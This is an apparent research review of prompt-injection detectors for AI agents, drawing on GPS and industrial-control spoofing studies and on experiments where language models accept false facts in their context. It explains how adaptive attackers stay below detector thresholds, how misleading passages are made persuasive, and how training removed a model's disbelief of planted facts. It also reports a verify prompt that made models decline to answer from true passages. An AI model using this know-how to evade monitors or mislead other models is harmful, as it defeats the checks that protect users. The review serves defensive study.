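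No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding false alarms on these prompts to 10%, partly because many of the harmless prompts scored as high as real attacks. When the researchers added 419 harmless training examples that used security language, false alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public datasets. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, but a company that uses an agent for security work might see many prompts like them.

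A larger model can do better. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained a detector based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its performance at very low false-alarm rates. The table applies their results to the 10,000 inputs with 10 attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
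| 0.5% | 87.8% | 8.8 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 6.5 | 10 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 4.8 | 5 | 49% |

The detector has to miss about half the attacks for about half its alarms to be real. This is somewhat optimistic, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data, which they say was a mistake. Earlier detectors did much worse. The best of them, Meta's PromptGuard, caught 9.4% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

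PromptShield did not cover tool calls, which supply much of what an agent reads. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on tool outputs from two sets of simulated tasks: AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel and banking, and τ-bench, which covers customer service. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, so the outputs were known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and coding answers with attacks inserted.

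The table gives results for six of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold, and the other three use thresholds that hold false alarms to 1%.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
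| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard caught nearly all the attacks on BIPIA and almost none on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, and it apparently learned what attacks look like in that setting. It also classified a tool's reply of "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence.

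Training on the attack sentences did not help PIGuard. It had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the unfamiliar ones. Horizon-Labs had trained on none of the test attacks that Liu searched for, but it had trained on other attacks planted in documents and tool outputs, and it did best on both sets of agent tasks. In Neyman and Pearson's terms, a detector needs a good model of attacks in the setting where it will be used.

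False alarms were not quite independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate the number of stopped tasks. AgentDojo tasks had 3.5 outputs on average. If every task had that many, and PIGuard's 29.5% false alarm rate applied independently to each output, PIGuard would stop about 70% of tasks. It actually stopped 59.8%, because task lengths vary and some tasks have several false alarms.

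Liu used only fixed, published attacks, and attackers who adapt to a detector would lower its detection rate. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.9% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the sample is too small to establish the 0.09% rate that the example of 10,000 inputs requires. That would take more than 3,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm.

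Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found similar instability. They trained several classifiers on 694 prompts, including jailbreaks, where users themselves try to obtain forbidden content. At 1% false alarms, their DeBERTa classifier caught 74% of attacks in a test set drawn from the same sources, though that set had only 40 harmless prompts. On a separate injection benchmark with 1,993 harmless prompts, it caught 10%. Allowing 5% false alarms raised this to 29%, and allowing 10% raised it to 45%. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, caught 33% on that benchmark at 5% false alarms. On another benchmark, where the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, it caught 0.3%.

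### Waiting for more evidence

A detector can improve on its curve by collecting more observations. If the observations are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so several weak signs can together provide strong evidence. The navigation monitor that sums its innovations benefits in the same way.

If an attack shifts a measurement by half its usual standard deviation, a single reading catches it only about 3% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate. Combining readings helps because the total shift grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the random noise in the total grows only with the square root of that number. After about 52 readings, the detection rate reaches 90% at the same false-alarm rate. An attack half as strong would take four times as many readings, about 208.

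Collecting more readings delays the decision. A receiver that gets two satellite updates a second collects 52 readings in under half a minute. An agent usually gets new evidence only by making another search or tool call, and an attack may consist of one sentence asking for one payment. The agent can postpone the payment while it investigates, but the user has to wait. If the agent tests its running total after every new reading, it also has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold than it would for a single test at the end.

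### What an alarm should trigger

In the deployments Liu describes, an alarm makes the software either discard the tool output or stop the task and ask a person. Liu counts the task as lost in both cases. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that responding to every alarm on a computer network is expensive, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its alarms. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

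A cheaper response makes a lower threshold worthwhile. If a response would prevent the whole loss from an attack, it pays when

odds of an attack > cost of the response to a harmless input / loss from an attack

If the agent buys the £95 flight and the offer is an attack, the user loses £95. If it refuses an honest offer, the user pays £45 more elsewhere. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only when the odds of an attack exceed 45/95, or 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. Suppose interrupting the user costs the equivalent of £1 and looking up the seller costs 10p. Asking the user is then worthwhile when the odds exceed about 0.01, and looking up the seller when they exceed about 0.001.

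Suppose 1 booking page in 1,000 is an attack. A request for a transfer to a private person has a likelihood ratio of 30, so it raises the odds of an attack from 1/999 to 30/999, or about 0.03. These odds are far too low to justify refusing the offer but high enough to justify a search. Suppose also that 80% of attackers and 5% of honest sellers are missing from the company register. If this seller is missing, the likelihood ratio is 16, which raises the odds to 0.48, just enough to refuse. If the seller is listed, the odds fall to about 0.006, and the agent can book the flight without asking the user.

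But the agent can multiply these ratios only if the two signs are independent among honest sellers and among attackers. Honest sole traders may well both use personal accounts and be missing from a company register. If half of the honest sellers with personal accounts are missing from the register, the second ratio is only 1.6. The odds then rise to 0.05, and the agent should ask the user instead of refusing.

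The same reasoning applies to a detector that passes its alarms to a slower, more careful check. In the example of 10,000 inputs, the first detector raised 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. A second check with 90% detection and 5% false alarms would leave about 8 true alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of about 62%. Overall detection would fall from 90% to 81%. This again assumes that the two checks make independent errors, but two classifiers trained on similar text may both flag a harmless discussion of security.

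Akinrele and Gowda tried something similar by sending only uncertain prompts to other inexpensive classifiers or by combining the classifiers' scores. On the benchmark with 1,993 harmless prompts, their first classifier alone caught 6% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, while three versions with a second stage caught between 0% and 2%. The second stage used the same text and training data as the first, whereas searching the company register would add new information.

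Asking the user works only if the user takes the question seriously. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. At 8% precision, a user would see about eleven pointless questions for every useful one and might start approving them by habit. Axelsson also repeats old advice to burglars to get past electronic alarms during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

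## How far can an attacker go while every input still looks plausible?

Most tests of injection detectors, including Liu's, use a fixed collection of attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, would choose an input just below the detector's threshold, and a milder one if the threshold dropped. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues point out that the detection rate against such an attacker is zero at every threshold, so an ROC curve can't show which detector is better. Instead, they measure how much damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time and compare that with the average time between false alarms.

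### Attacks that raise no unusual alarms

Engineers use "stealthy" for several kinds of attack. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes two of them. A zero-alarm attack never pushes the test statistic above the alarm threshold, while a hidden attack raises alarms at the same rate as ordinary noise.

A zero-alarm attack can look suspicious because even the usual false alarms stop. If a receiver takes one reading a second and has a 1% false-alarm rate, it should raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. The chance of ten minutes without one is 0.2%, so an operator who noticed the silence would have reason to investigate.

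A hidden attack avoids this problem and can do more harm. A simple detector registers only whether a reading is over the threshold, not by how much. If noise sets off 1% of readings, the attacker can make 1% of readings as wrong as they like. Hashemi and colleagues therefore found no finite limit on what a hidden attack can do. In their simulations, alarm readings at twice the threshold made little difference to the outcome, but those at 10 or 100 times the threshold clearly changed it. A receiver could prevent this by discarding every reading that raised an alarm, but it would lose 1% of its genuine readings.

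Both definitions assume an attacker who knows the system's model, filter and threshold, and can read and replace every measurement. A system that survives an attacker this strong will also survive weaker ones. Hashemi and colleagues compare this assumption to designing a building for a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake.

### A push of 4.6 metres per update

For the vehicle on the road, innovations normally have a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the 1% threshold for their normalised square is 6.63. The largest single offset that passes is therefore 5 × √6.63, or 12.9 metres. The filter gives each satellite fix a weight of 0.36, so this offset moves its estimate by 4.6 metres. A zero-alarm attacker who repeats this at every update, once a second, can push the estimate nearly 280 metres off in a minute.

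A test that accumulates evidence over 30 readings halves the attacker's speed, but the attack can still continue indefinitely. The test's 1% threshold is 50.9, an average of 1.70 per reading, which allows an offset of 6.5 metres and a push of about 2.3 metres per update.

Squaring the innovations discards their direction, which is what most reveals this attack. The attacker's innovations must all point the same way, whereas genuine ones fall on both sides of zero and largely cancel out. The signed sum of 30 genuine innovations has a standard deviation of 5 × √30, or 27.4 metres, and exceeds 70.5 metres in either direction only 1% of the time. An attacker adding 6.5 metres per reading would pass that limit at about the eleventh reading. To stay below it for all 30, the attacker would have to slow to 0.8 metres per update.

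| Test, at a 1% false-alarm rate | Largest steady offset | Push per update | Hidden error after 30 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading separately | 12.9 m | 4.6 m | 139 m |
| Sum of 30 squared innovations | 6.5 m | 2.3 m | 70 m |
| Sum of 30 innovations with signs | 2.4 m | 0.8 m | 25 m |

The signed sum of the innovations works well because it nearly measures the damage itself. The total push is 0.36 times that sum, so limiting the sum also limits the push.

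These figures are idealised in the attacker's favour, because the attacker has to know the receiver's prediction exactly and add no noise to the chosen offset. If the innovation kept its ordinary noise, an attacker aiming for 12.9 metres would raise an alarm on half the readings. The calculation also keeps the filter's weight constant, so sensor drift has to return the prediction's standard deviation to 3 metres before every update. If better motion sensors kept it at 1 metre, the filter would give each fix a weight of 0.06, and the largest push would fall from 4.6 metres to 0.6 metres.

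### Errors that fade and errors that accumulate

Whether the hidden error has a limit depends on what happens to old errors. Suppose 10% of any error disappears between updates, as it might in a heated tank that tends to return to room temperature. An attacker who adds at most 4.6 units per update can never push the error past 46 units, because at that point the system loses as much as the attacker adds.

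Hashemi and colleagues do the same calculation for systems with several variables. The threshold confines the attacker's choices at each step to an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. They work out how the system would stretch, rotate and shrink that ellipse over time, then add up the contributions of all past steps. The result encloses the reachable set, which is every state that a zero-alarm attack could reach. If it includes a state in which a tank overflows, the detector can't guarantee safety.

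Position errors don't fade in this way. A vehicle that calculates its position from its last estimate and its sensed motion carries a 10-metre error forward undiminished. Jovanov and Pajic (2017) show in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* that, in general, a hidden error can grow without limit if the system carries some errors forward this way and the attacker controls all the sensors that would reveal them.

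An attacker may need to work slowly to keep every input plausible. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who slowly falsified the reported liquid level in a chemical reactor, so that the controller kept adding liquid. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began. A chi-squared detector raised no alarm before the level crossed the safety limit.

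### What a cautious threshold costs

A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms also gives the attacker more room. This is worse when engineers don't know the exact distribution of the noise, because the 6.63 threshold is right only if the noise follows a bell curve. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, calculated a threshold that keeps its promised false-alarm rate for any noise distribution with a known mean and variance:

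threshold = number of sensor outputs / permitted false-alarm rate

If the distribution of normal noise is unknown, the threshold for one output and a 1% rate is 100 instead of 6.63. On the road, this raises the largest hidden offset from 12.9 to 50 metres, and the push per update from 4.6 to 18. An agent that reads web pages has far less information about the normal variation in its inputs than this receiver does.

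Better predictions and tests with memory improve the trade-off. Urbina and colleagues measured this on a room-sized water treatment plant, using attacks designed to stay below each detector's threshold. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes. Attackers needed less than three minutes to push the pH below 5 undetected against two simpler models of the water's chemistry. They needed more than five minutes against the most detailed model, but no model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely.

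The researchers also attacked a water tank, which would overflow once the real level was 0.3 metres above the reported one. A detector that judged each reading separately could prevent an overflow only with a threshold so low that it raised many false alarms. A detector that added up deviations over time prevented it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. The attacks lasted 40 minutes on average, so this doesn't show that the tank would be safe during a day-long attack.

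### A limit for every possible detector

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, derived a limit on damage that holds whatever test the defender uses, including any that might do better than the ones in these examples. Their attacker tampers with the commands sent to a machine but not with its sensors.

They measure how detectable an attack is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical distance between the readings with and without the attack. It is the average log-likelihood ratio over readings taken during an attack, so it shows how much evidence a typical reading provides.

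Bai and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector can keep its detection rate above a fixed level while its false-alarm rate falls faster than e^(−εk), where k is the number of readings. To qualify, an attack must have a long-run divergence per reading of no more than ε. For a system with one sensor output, the worst such attack satisfies

r − 1 − ln r = 2ε

Here r is the variance of the innovations during the attack divided by their normal variance. The attack adds r − 1 times the normal variance to the average squared error of the system's predictions.

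The table covers an attacker who tampers with the road vehicle's steering and throttle commands but not its satellite fixes. It gives the error this attacker can add to the predicted position, and roughly how many readings the best detector needs to bring its false-alarm rate down to 1%.

| Innovation variance, relative to normal | ε | Typical added error | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.002 | 1.6 m | 2,000 |
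| 2 times | 0.15 | 5 m | 30 |
| 4 times | 0.81 | 8.7 m | 6 |

An attacker who settles for 1.6 metres of damage instead of 5, about a third as much, can stay hidden more than sixty times as long. At ε = 0, no detector can do better than guessing, but the attacker can't do any damage.

The most damaging attack in this setting is random noise rather than a steady drift. Bai and colleagues show that an attack becomes easier to detect when individual innovations take unusual values or when each one helps predict the next. Innovations that keep the same sign are predictable in this second way, which is why the signed sum caught the drift so quickly.

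Their reassuring result for ε = 0 depends on the sensors the attacker does not control. An attacker who forges the satellite fixes can scatter them around the receiver's own predictions by the normal amount. No test can then distinguish the innovations from normal ones, but the receiver has lost its only source of correction. In the road example, the false corrections and the drift of the motion sensors would each add a random error of 1.8 metres per update. After 100 updates the typical error would be about 25 metres, although the attacker could not choose its direction without making the attack detectable.

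The definition of ε-stealthy is also fairly lenient. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) notes that evidence can build up at a constant rate under this definition, so a defender may eventually catch the attack. It proposes a stricter definition, in which the best detector never beats random guessing by more than ε, however long it watches. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) derives explicit formulas for the trade-off between stealth and damage. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) uses the same distance to look for constant offsets.

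### False routes shaped like real roads

An attacker can also avoid detection by exploiting regularities in the world. A driver following spoken directions can tell that something is wrong if the navigation system announces a right turn where there is none. Random false positions would soon lead to such a mismatch.

In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) looked for false GPS positions that would seem plausible to a driver. Their method finds a false route on the map with the same shape as a different route on the real roads. The driver hears "turn right" where a right turn exists, takes it, and ends up somewhere else. They capped the drift of the false position at 400 metres because errors of that size are common in ordinary driving.

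The researchers tested the method on records of 600 taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston, and report an average of 1,547 candidate routes per trip. The simpler of their two search methods found 335 per trip, with at least one for every trip, and the more thorough one found 3,507. In two tests with their own car, the driver followed the directions to places 2.1 and 2.5 kilometres from the intended destination.

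Zeng and colleagues then asked 40 people in the United States and China to make deliveries in a driving simulator, telling them it was a usability test. The map showed Budapest, a city the participants didn't know. Each drove the same route up to four times, with conditions improving from a rainy night to a clear day so that the deception became easier to spot. Thirty-eight of the 40 went to the wrong destination every time.

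The two participants who noticed the attack had compared the navigation display with details that the attack did not imitate. Both saw that they were on a highway while the display showed a local road, and one also checked a petrol station and the street names. Almost all the participants noticed the satellite signal disappear for about 30 seconds when the attack began, but they carried on. Most had experienced such failures before, and these frequent innocent faults had made them slower to suspect an attack.

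The study used a single route, and one participant said that nobody fears a crash in a simulator. Participants may also have found foreign street names harder to check. But half of them had a background in computer science, and the researchers suspect that the general public would be easier to deceive.

A driver can deceive a tracker even when it checks satellite positions against motion sensors, which measure turns without relying on the driver's attention. Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir (2019), in *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, considered a dishonest driver whose employer tracks a valuable cargo by both methods. The driver wants to go elsewhere while the tracker reports the assigned route. The gyroscope and accelerometer still give accurate readings, but the driver picks a real route whose turns, curves and distances match the assigned one closely enough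 that those readings are consistent with the false report.

Narain and colleagues based their definition of "closely enough" on the errors of ordinary phone sensors. Turns could differ by up to 5.5 degrees. Distances between turns could be from a fifth to more than three times the reported length, because a phone's accelerometer measures distance very badly. A compass would reveal a route that runs in a different direction, but the researchers found they could falsify its readings too.

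They simulated 1,000 assigned trips in each of ten cities. In every city, at least 10% of the routes allowed the driver to reach places as far as 30 kilometres from the assigned destination. Chicago and Manhattan were the most vulnerable because the blocks in a street grid look much alike. More than 40% of routes there allowed a diversion of 15 kilometres or more. They also drove ten routes with diversions of 0.7 to 2.1 kilometres, and all ten succeeded.

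This is consistent with Tanıl and colleagues' promising results for aircraft, because the spoofer in that case could not fully predict the aircraft's movements. The cargo driver controls the vehicle's motion, and the tracker only loosely compares that motion with the reported route. The motion sensors are independent of the satellite signals, but the attacker can influence what the sensors measure.

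### Making imitation harder

More precise sensors would leave fewer matching routes. When Narain and colleagues repeated their simulations with a turn tolerance of 1.4 degrees and tighter limits on curves and distances, far fewer routes allowed diversions of more than 5 kilometres. But sensors that precise cost thousands of dollars, and a driver can add noise by accelerating hard and changing lanes.

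Choosing a route with unusual curves and turns worked better and needed no new hardware. The researchers reversed their search to find such routes, and selected the one with the fewest look-alikes elsewhere in the city. The employer can use the same calculation to find out in advance where a driver could still divert the cargo. Checking a prediction is useful only if the prediction is specific, and "three right turns, each after a few hundred metres" fits many routes in Manhattan.

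A defender can also narrow the range of values that the system accepts. Aircraft improve their satellite fixes with broadcast corrections. A forged correction can shift an aircraft's computed position without affecting its computed speed or acceleration, so comparing those with the motion sensors does not detect the forgery. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* (2026) explains that the message format allows very large corrections because it was designed when the US government deliberately degraded GPS. The government stopped, but the format for the older L1 signal stayed the same. A spoofer who combined large corrections with control over which satellites the receiver uses could cause a position error of up to 32 kilometres on L1 and 6 kilometres on the newer L5.

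The proposed limits are based on the satellites' past performance. The receiver compares each GPS satellite's correction with the median correction. It stops trusting the correction service if two or more corrections differ from the median by much more than their stated uncertainties allow. It requires at least two because a single satellite might really have failed, whereas no two GPS satellites failed at once between 2008 and 2025. The receiver also drops any single satellite whose correction is both abnormal and larger than 30 metres.

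| Signal | Worst position error now | Worst error with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 32 km | 300–1,500 m |
| L5 | 6 km | 150–750 m |

The limits would rarely cause false alarms. Genuine corrections stayed below half the threshold on the days that Inside GNSS reports, and the limits would have excluded a GPS satellite at most four times in 18 years. But the best figure, 150 metres, is almost four times the 40-metre horizontal alert limit for an LPV-200 approach. The limits also don't cover some kinds of correction, and an attacker who forged ranging signals from the correction satellites could still cause an error of any size. Cryptographic authentication would close more of these gaps, but it is several years away.

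Jovanov and Pajic showed that short runs of authenticated readings at regular intervals keep the hidden error bounded, even if the attacker knows exactly which readings the system will authenticate. If every tenth fix in the road example is authenticated, the estimate is about 42 metres off after nine pushes of 4.6 metres, and the tenth fix produces an innovation more than eight standard deviations from zero. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep the estimate much closer to the true position. In three simulated car systems, authenticating fewer than 10% of messages kept the car under satisfactory control.

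Other defences exploit what the attacker doesn't know. Small errors in tracking an aircraft's movements can expose a spoofer, and a defender can deliberately make a system harder to track. Azzam and colleagues describe systems that add a secret, random variation to their commands. Genuine sensor readings reflect the machine's response to this variation, which an attacker can't reproduce without knowing the variation. The variation also makes the machine run less smoothly, which may be unacceptable where safety is critical.

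Azzam and colleagues propose continuously calculating whether a hidden attack could take the plant from its present state to a dangerous one before the detector raised an alarm, and warning the operators when that becomes likely. The operators can then save evidence or move the plant to a safer state. This method doesn't detect attacks, so they may get a warning when there is no attacker.

### When a plausible value does all the damage

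Urbina and colleagues contrast ordinary information systems, where an attack mostly either succeeds or fails, with industrial plants, where damage comes in degrees. An attacker who has to keep a plant's false readings close to the prediction must do less harm or take longer to do it. A plausibility check limits damage only where damage grows with deviation from the prediction.

Checking plausibility limits the harm an attacker can do through some inputs but not others. Suppose an agent booking a flight to Lisbon knows that the airline charges £140 and rejects any fare more than £20 above that. A dishonest seller can then overcharge the user by at most £20, and a narrower margin would reduce the loss. But an attacker can replace the account number on a genuine booking page. One valid account number is as plausible as another, so there is no margin to narrow, and the user loses the whole fare.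 Similarly, a false article can reverse an agent's answer without containing any odd details.

The signed sum is also hard to transfer. Its nearest equivalent would be to check whether many small claims, each believable, all favour the same seller. But honest sellers also choose claims that favour themselves, so their pages would fail the check too.

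## Do language models notice text that contradicts what they know?

A language model can compare a document with what it learned in training, much as a receiver compares a satellite fix with its predicted position. If a model has learned that a drug's maximum daily dose is 30 milligrams, it should treat a web page that lists the maximum as 300 as suspect. The facts test depends on the model making this comparison.

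Noticing a conflict, reporting it and acting on it are separate steps. A model notices a conflict if the contradiction leaves a trace in its internal activity, reports it if it tells the user, and acts on it if it declines to use the claim. Most studies record only the final answer, so they measure whether the model acted on the conflict. A model that repeats a false claim may still have noticed the conflict, just as almost all the drivers in the Budapest simulation noticed the satellite signal disappear and drove on.

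### How researchers create a conflict

Researchers first ask a model a question without any document and treat its answer as what it knows. They then write a document that supports a different answer and ask again with the document in the prompt. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) applies this method to programming and classifies the second answer by whether it matches the model's original answer, the document, or neither.

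Wu, Wu and Zou (*ClashEval*, 2024) did this with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, invented or comical ones. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, which their medical source gave as 30 milligrams. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20. It answered 30 when given the genuine text and 45 when the dose in the text was changed to 45, but it stayed at 20 when the dose was changed to 3, 12 or 300.

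### What models accepted in 2023 and 2024

Wu and colleagues tested six models on questions where a document contradicted the model's own answer. When the model was right and the document was wrong, the rate at which the model adopted the document's answer ranged from 31% for Claude Opus to 63% for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o at 61%. The models made the opposite error much less often, keeping their own wrong answer in 4–7% of cases where the document was right.

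The models gave some weight to their own knowledge. The further an altered value was from a model's original answer, the less often the model adopted it. Models also adopted the document's answer 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject, for each 10-point increase in the probability they assigned to their own answer. A Kalman filter similarly gives a measurement less weight when its own prediction is precise, but the effect in these models was weak. Even at the steepest rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would reduce adoption by only 45 points.

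Wu and colleagues then tried a rule that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. With this rule, GPT-4o accepted wrong documents about two-thirds less often but rejected correct ones four times as often. Overall accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, with equal weight given to conflicts where the document is wrong and conflicts where the model is wrong. Based on these results, the rule would lower accuracy if the document were wrong in fewer than about a quarter of conflicts, as seems likely for an agent that reads mostly honest pages.

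Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, compared different kinds of false text. They altered facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used a language model to write supporting passages in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news story. Twelve open-weight models then answered questions with one altered passage in the prompt. Counting only questions that a model could otherwise answer correctly, the researchers calculated

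memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + altered answers)

The ratio was below 50% for every model, so all of them followed the passage more often than their own knowledge. Xie and colleagues had already found in 2023 that models readily accept outside evidence when it is the only evidence they are given.

The models were most easily misled when the passage did not contradict their knowledge outright. Some passages made claims about the future, such as that Elon Musk would be running Google in 2035. Others described a different person with the same name, such as an Elon Musk who had studied at Carnegie Mellon. Su and colleagues conclude that subtle conflicts confuse models more than plain factual errors do. But a model can't know that the claim about 2035 is false, and two men with the same name can have attended different universities. Accepting such a passage may therefore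 be reasonable, and an attacker who chooses claims like these leaves no contradiction for the facts test to detect.

### Plausible contradictions

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, graded contradictions by plausibility. They used questions with more than one acceptable answer, and counted a model as believing an answer only if it consistently confirmed that answer and rejected the alternative. The plausible contradiction was a passage supporting the alternative, and GPT-4o rewrote passages to create implausible ones. For example, if a model believed that a boulder caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one would attribute them to a dance party.

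In one task, the prompt told the model to ignore the passage and answer only from its own belief. The table shows how often it did so.

| Model | Passage agrees with the model | Implausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 71.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 51.4% | 18.4% |
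| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 50.4% | 31.6% |

GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, scored more than 55 points lower when given a plausible passage that it had been told to ignore. Such passages misled models more when they included a short explanation of why the alternative was right, which reduced Qwen2.5-14B's score from 25.7% to 4.1%. Models also had trouble setting aside their own knowledge. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that matched what it knew.

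The plausible passages came from real sources and were not lies, so a model that followed one disobeyed the prompt but did not necessarily give a false answer. But an attacker could write equally plausible passages.

Another task from Sun and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether models report a contradiction. The prompt told the model to combine its own knowledge with the passage, warned that the passage might be unreliable, and asked for every correct choice. The expected response named both answers. The five open-weight models named both in at most 2% of cases when the contradiction was plausible, and in 6–14% when it was implausible. But the prompt did not ask whether the sources disagreed, so a model may have chosen only the answer it considered best.

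### The same claim in nineteen styles

A language model's response to a claim also depends on how the claim is worded, unlike a receiver's innovation, which depends only on numbers. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (July 2026), Du, Wastl and colleagues wrote a false version of each of 3,462 facts in 19 styles. They asked each model whether the true version was correct and whether the false one was. They counted a model as persuaded only if it got both questions wrong, and excluded facts it did not already know. The final comparison covered 16 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters.

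Models were unusually likely to accept claims that had a formal tone, cited an authority, or took the form of a command, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France." They were also more likely to accept claims that appealed to emotion or addressed the model as if it were a child. They were less likely to accept claims that were phrased as questions, hedged, or reported as someone else's belief.

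Some of these differences reflect good comprehension. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't assert that London is the capital, whereas "Suppose London is the capital of France", another persuasive style, asks the model to accept the premise. But a command to remember a claim isn't evidence for it, and anyone can falsely cite an authority, so attackers can easily add either.

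Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models were harder to persuade of false claims than smaller ones, but Qwen3 models showed no such trend. Training a model to follow instructions usually made it less likely to accept false claims, but Qwen3-8B became about 18 points more likely to accept them. Du and colleagues did not test any of the large commercial models that many agents run on, and those models may respond differently.

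### Signs of disbelief inside a model

Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to measure whether it notices a contradiction. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it points towards. Words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared well above their usual level when the prompt contained a false fact. Some of these readings used text that another version of the model had written, but the results were similar when the model only read the prompt.

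The model sometimes went along with the false fact anyway. When it did, it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt, with a phrase such as "the provided facts state". The user can then see where the claim came from, but gets no warning that it is false.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted to remove this disbelief because safety tests sometimes need a model to believe a false account of its situation. They put each false fact in a marked part of the prompt and trained the model on documents that treated thousands of these facts as true. On simple questions about false facts it had not seen in training, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The internal signs of disbelief almost disappeared for facts in the marked part. Further training can therefore remove a model's ability to notice a conflict.

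*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) also finds that models' internal activity differs between conflicting and non-conflicting inputs. The difference appears in deeper layers when recognising the conflict takes world knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Software could use this difference to raise an alarm even when the model's answer follows the text. The software would need access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model from a developer usually don't have.

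### Telling a model to check

Telling a model to check what it reads can make the problem worse. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, wrote true and false passages about dated news events and compared several prompts. In a neutral prompt, they told the model that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer it believed correct. In a "verify" prompt, they told it to check whether the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, then either answer from the passage or decline.

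On events that the models could have learned about in training, the verify prompt raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 43% to 75%, and o4-mini's from 34% to 87%. It also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages from 92% to 63%, mostly because the model declined to answer. One question was which caucus two members of the US Congress had tried to form in April 2021. Under the neutral prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether the passage was true or false. Under the verify prompt, it accepted the false passage, which called it the "Freedom First Caucus", and declined to answer when given the true one.

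The verify prompt mostly asks the model to check the passage itself, so a well-written false passage passes because it is sufficient, relevant and consistent. The prompt also tells the model to base its answer on the passage. To separate the two effects, Lai and Huang tested a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for any checks. On 902 questions about recent events, this prompt raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 82% to 97%. The figure for the verify prompt was 96%, so the checks offset very little of the increase caused by giving the passage priority.

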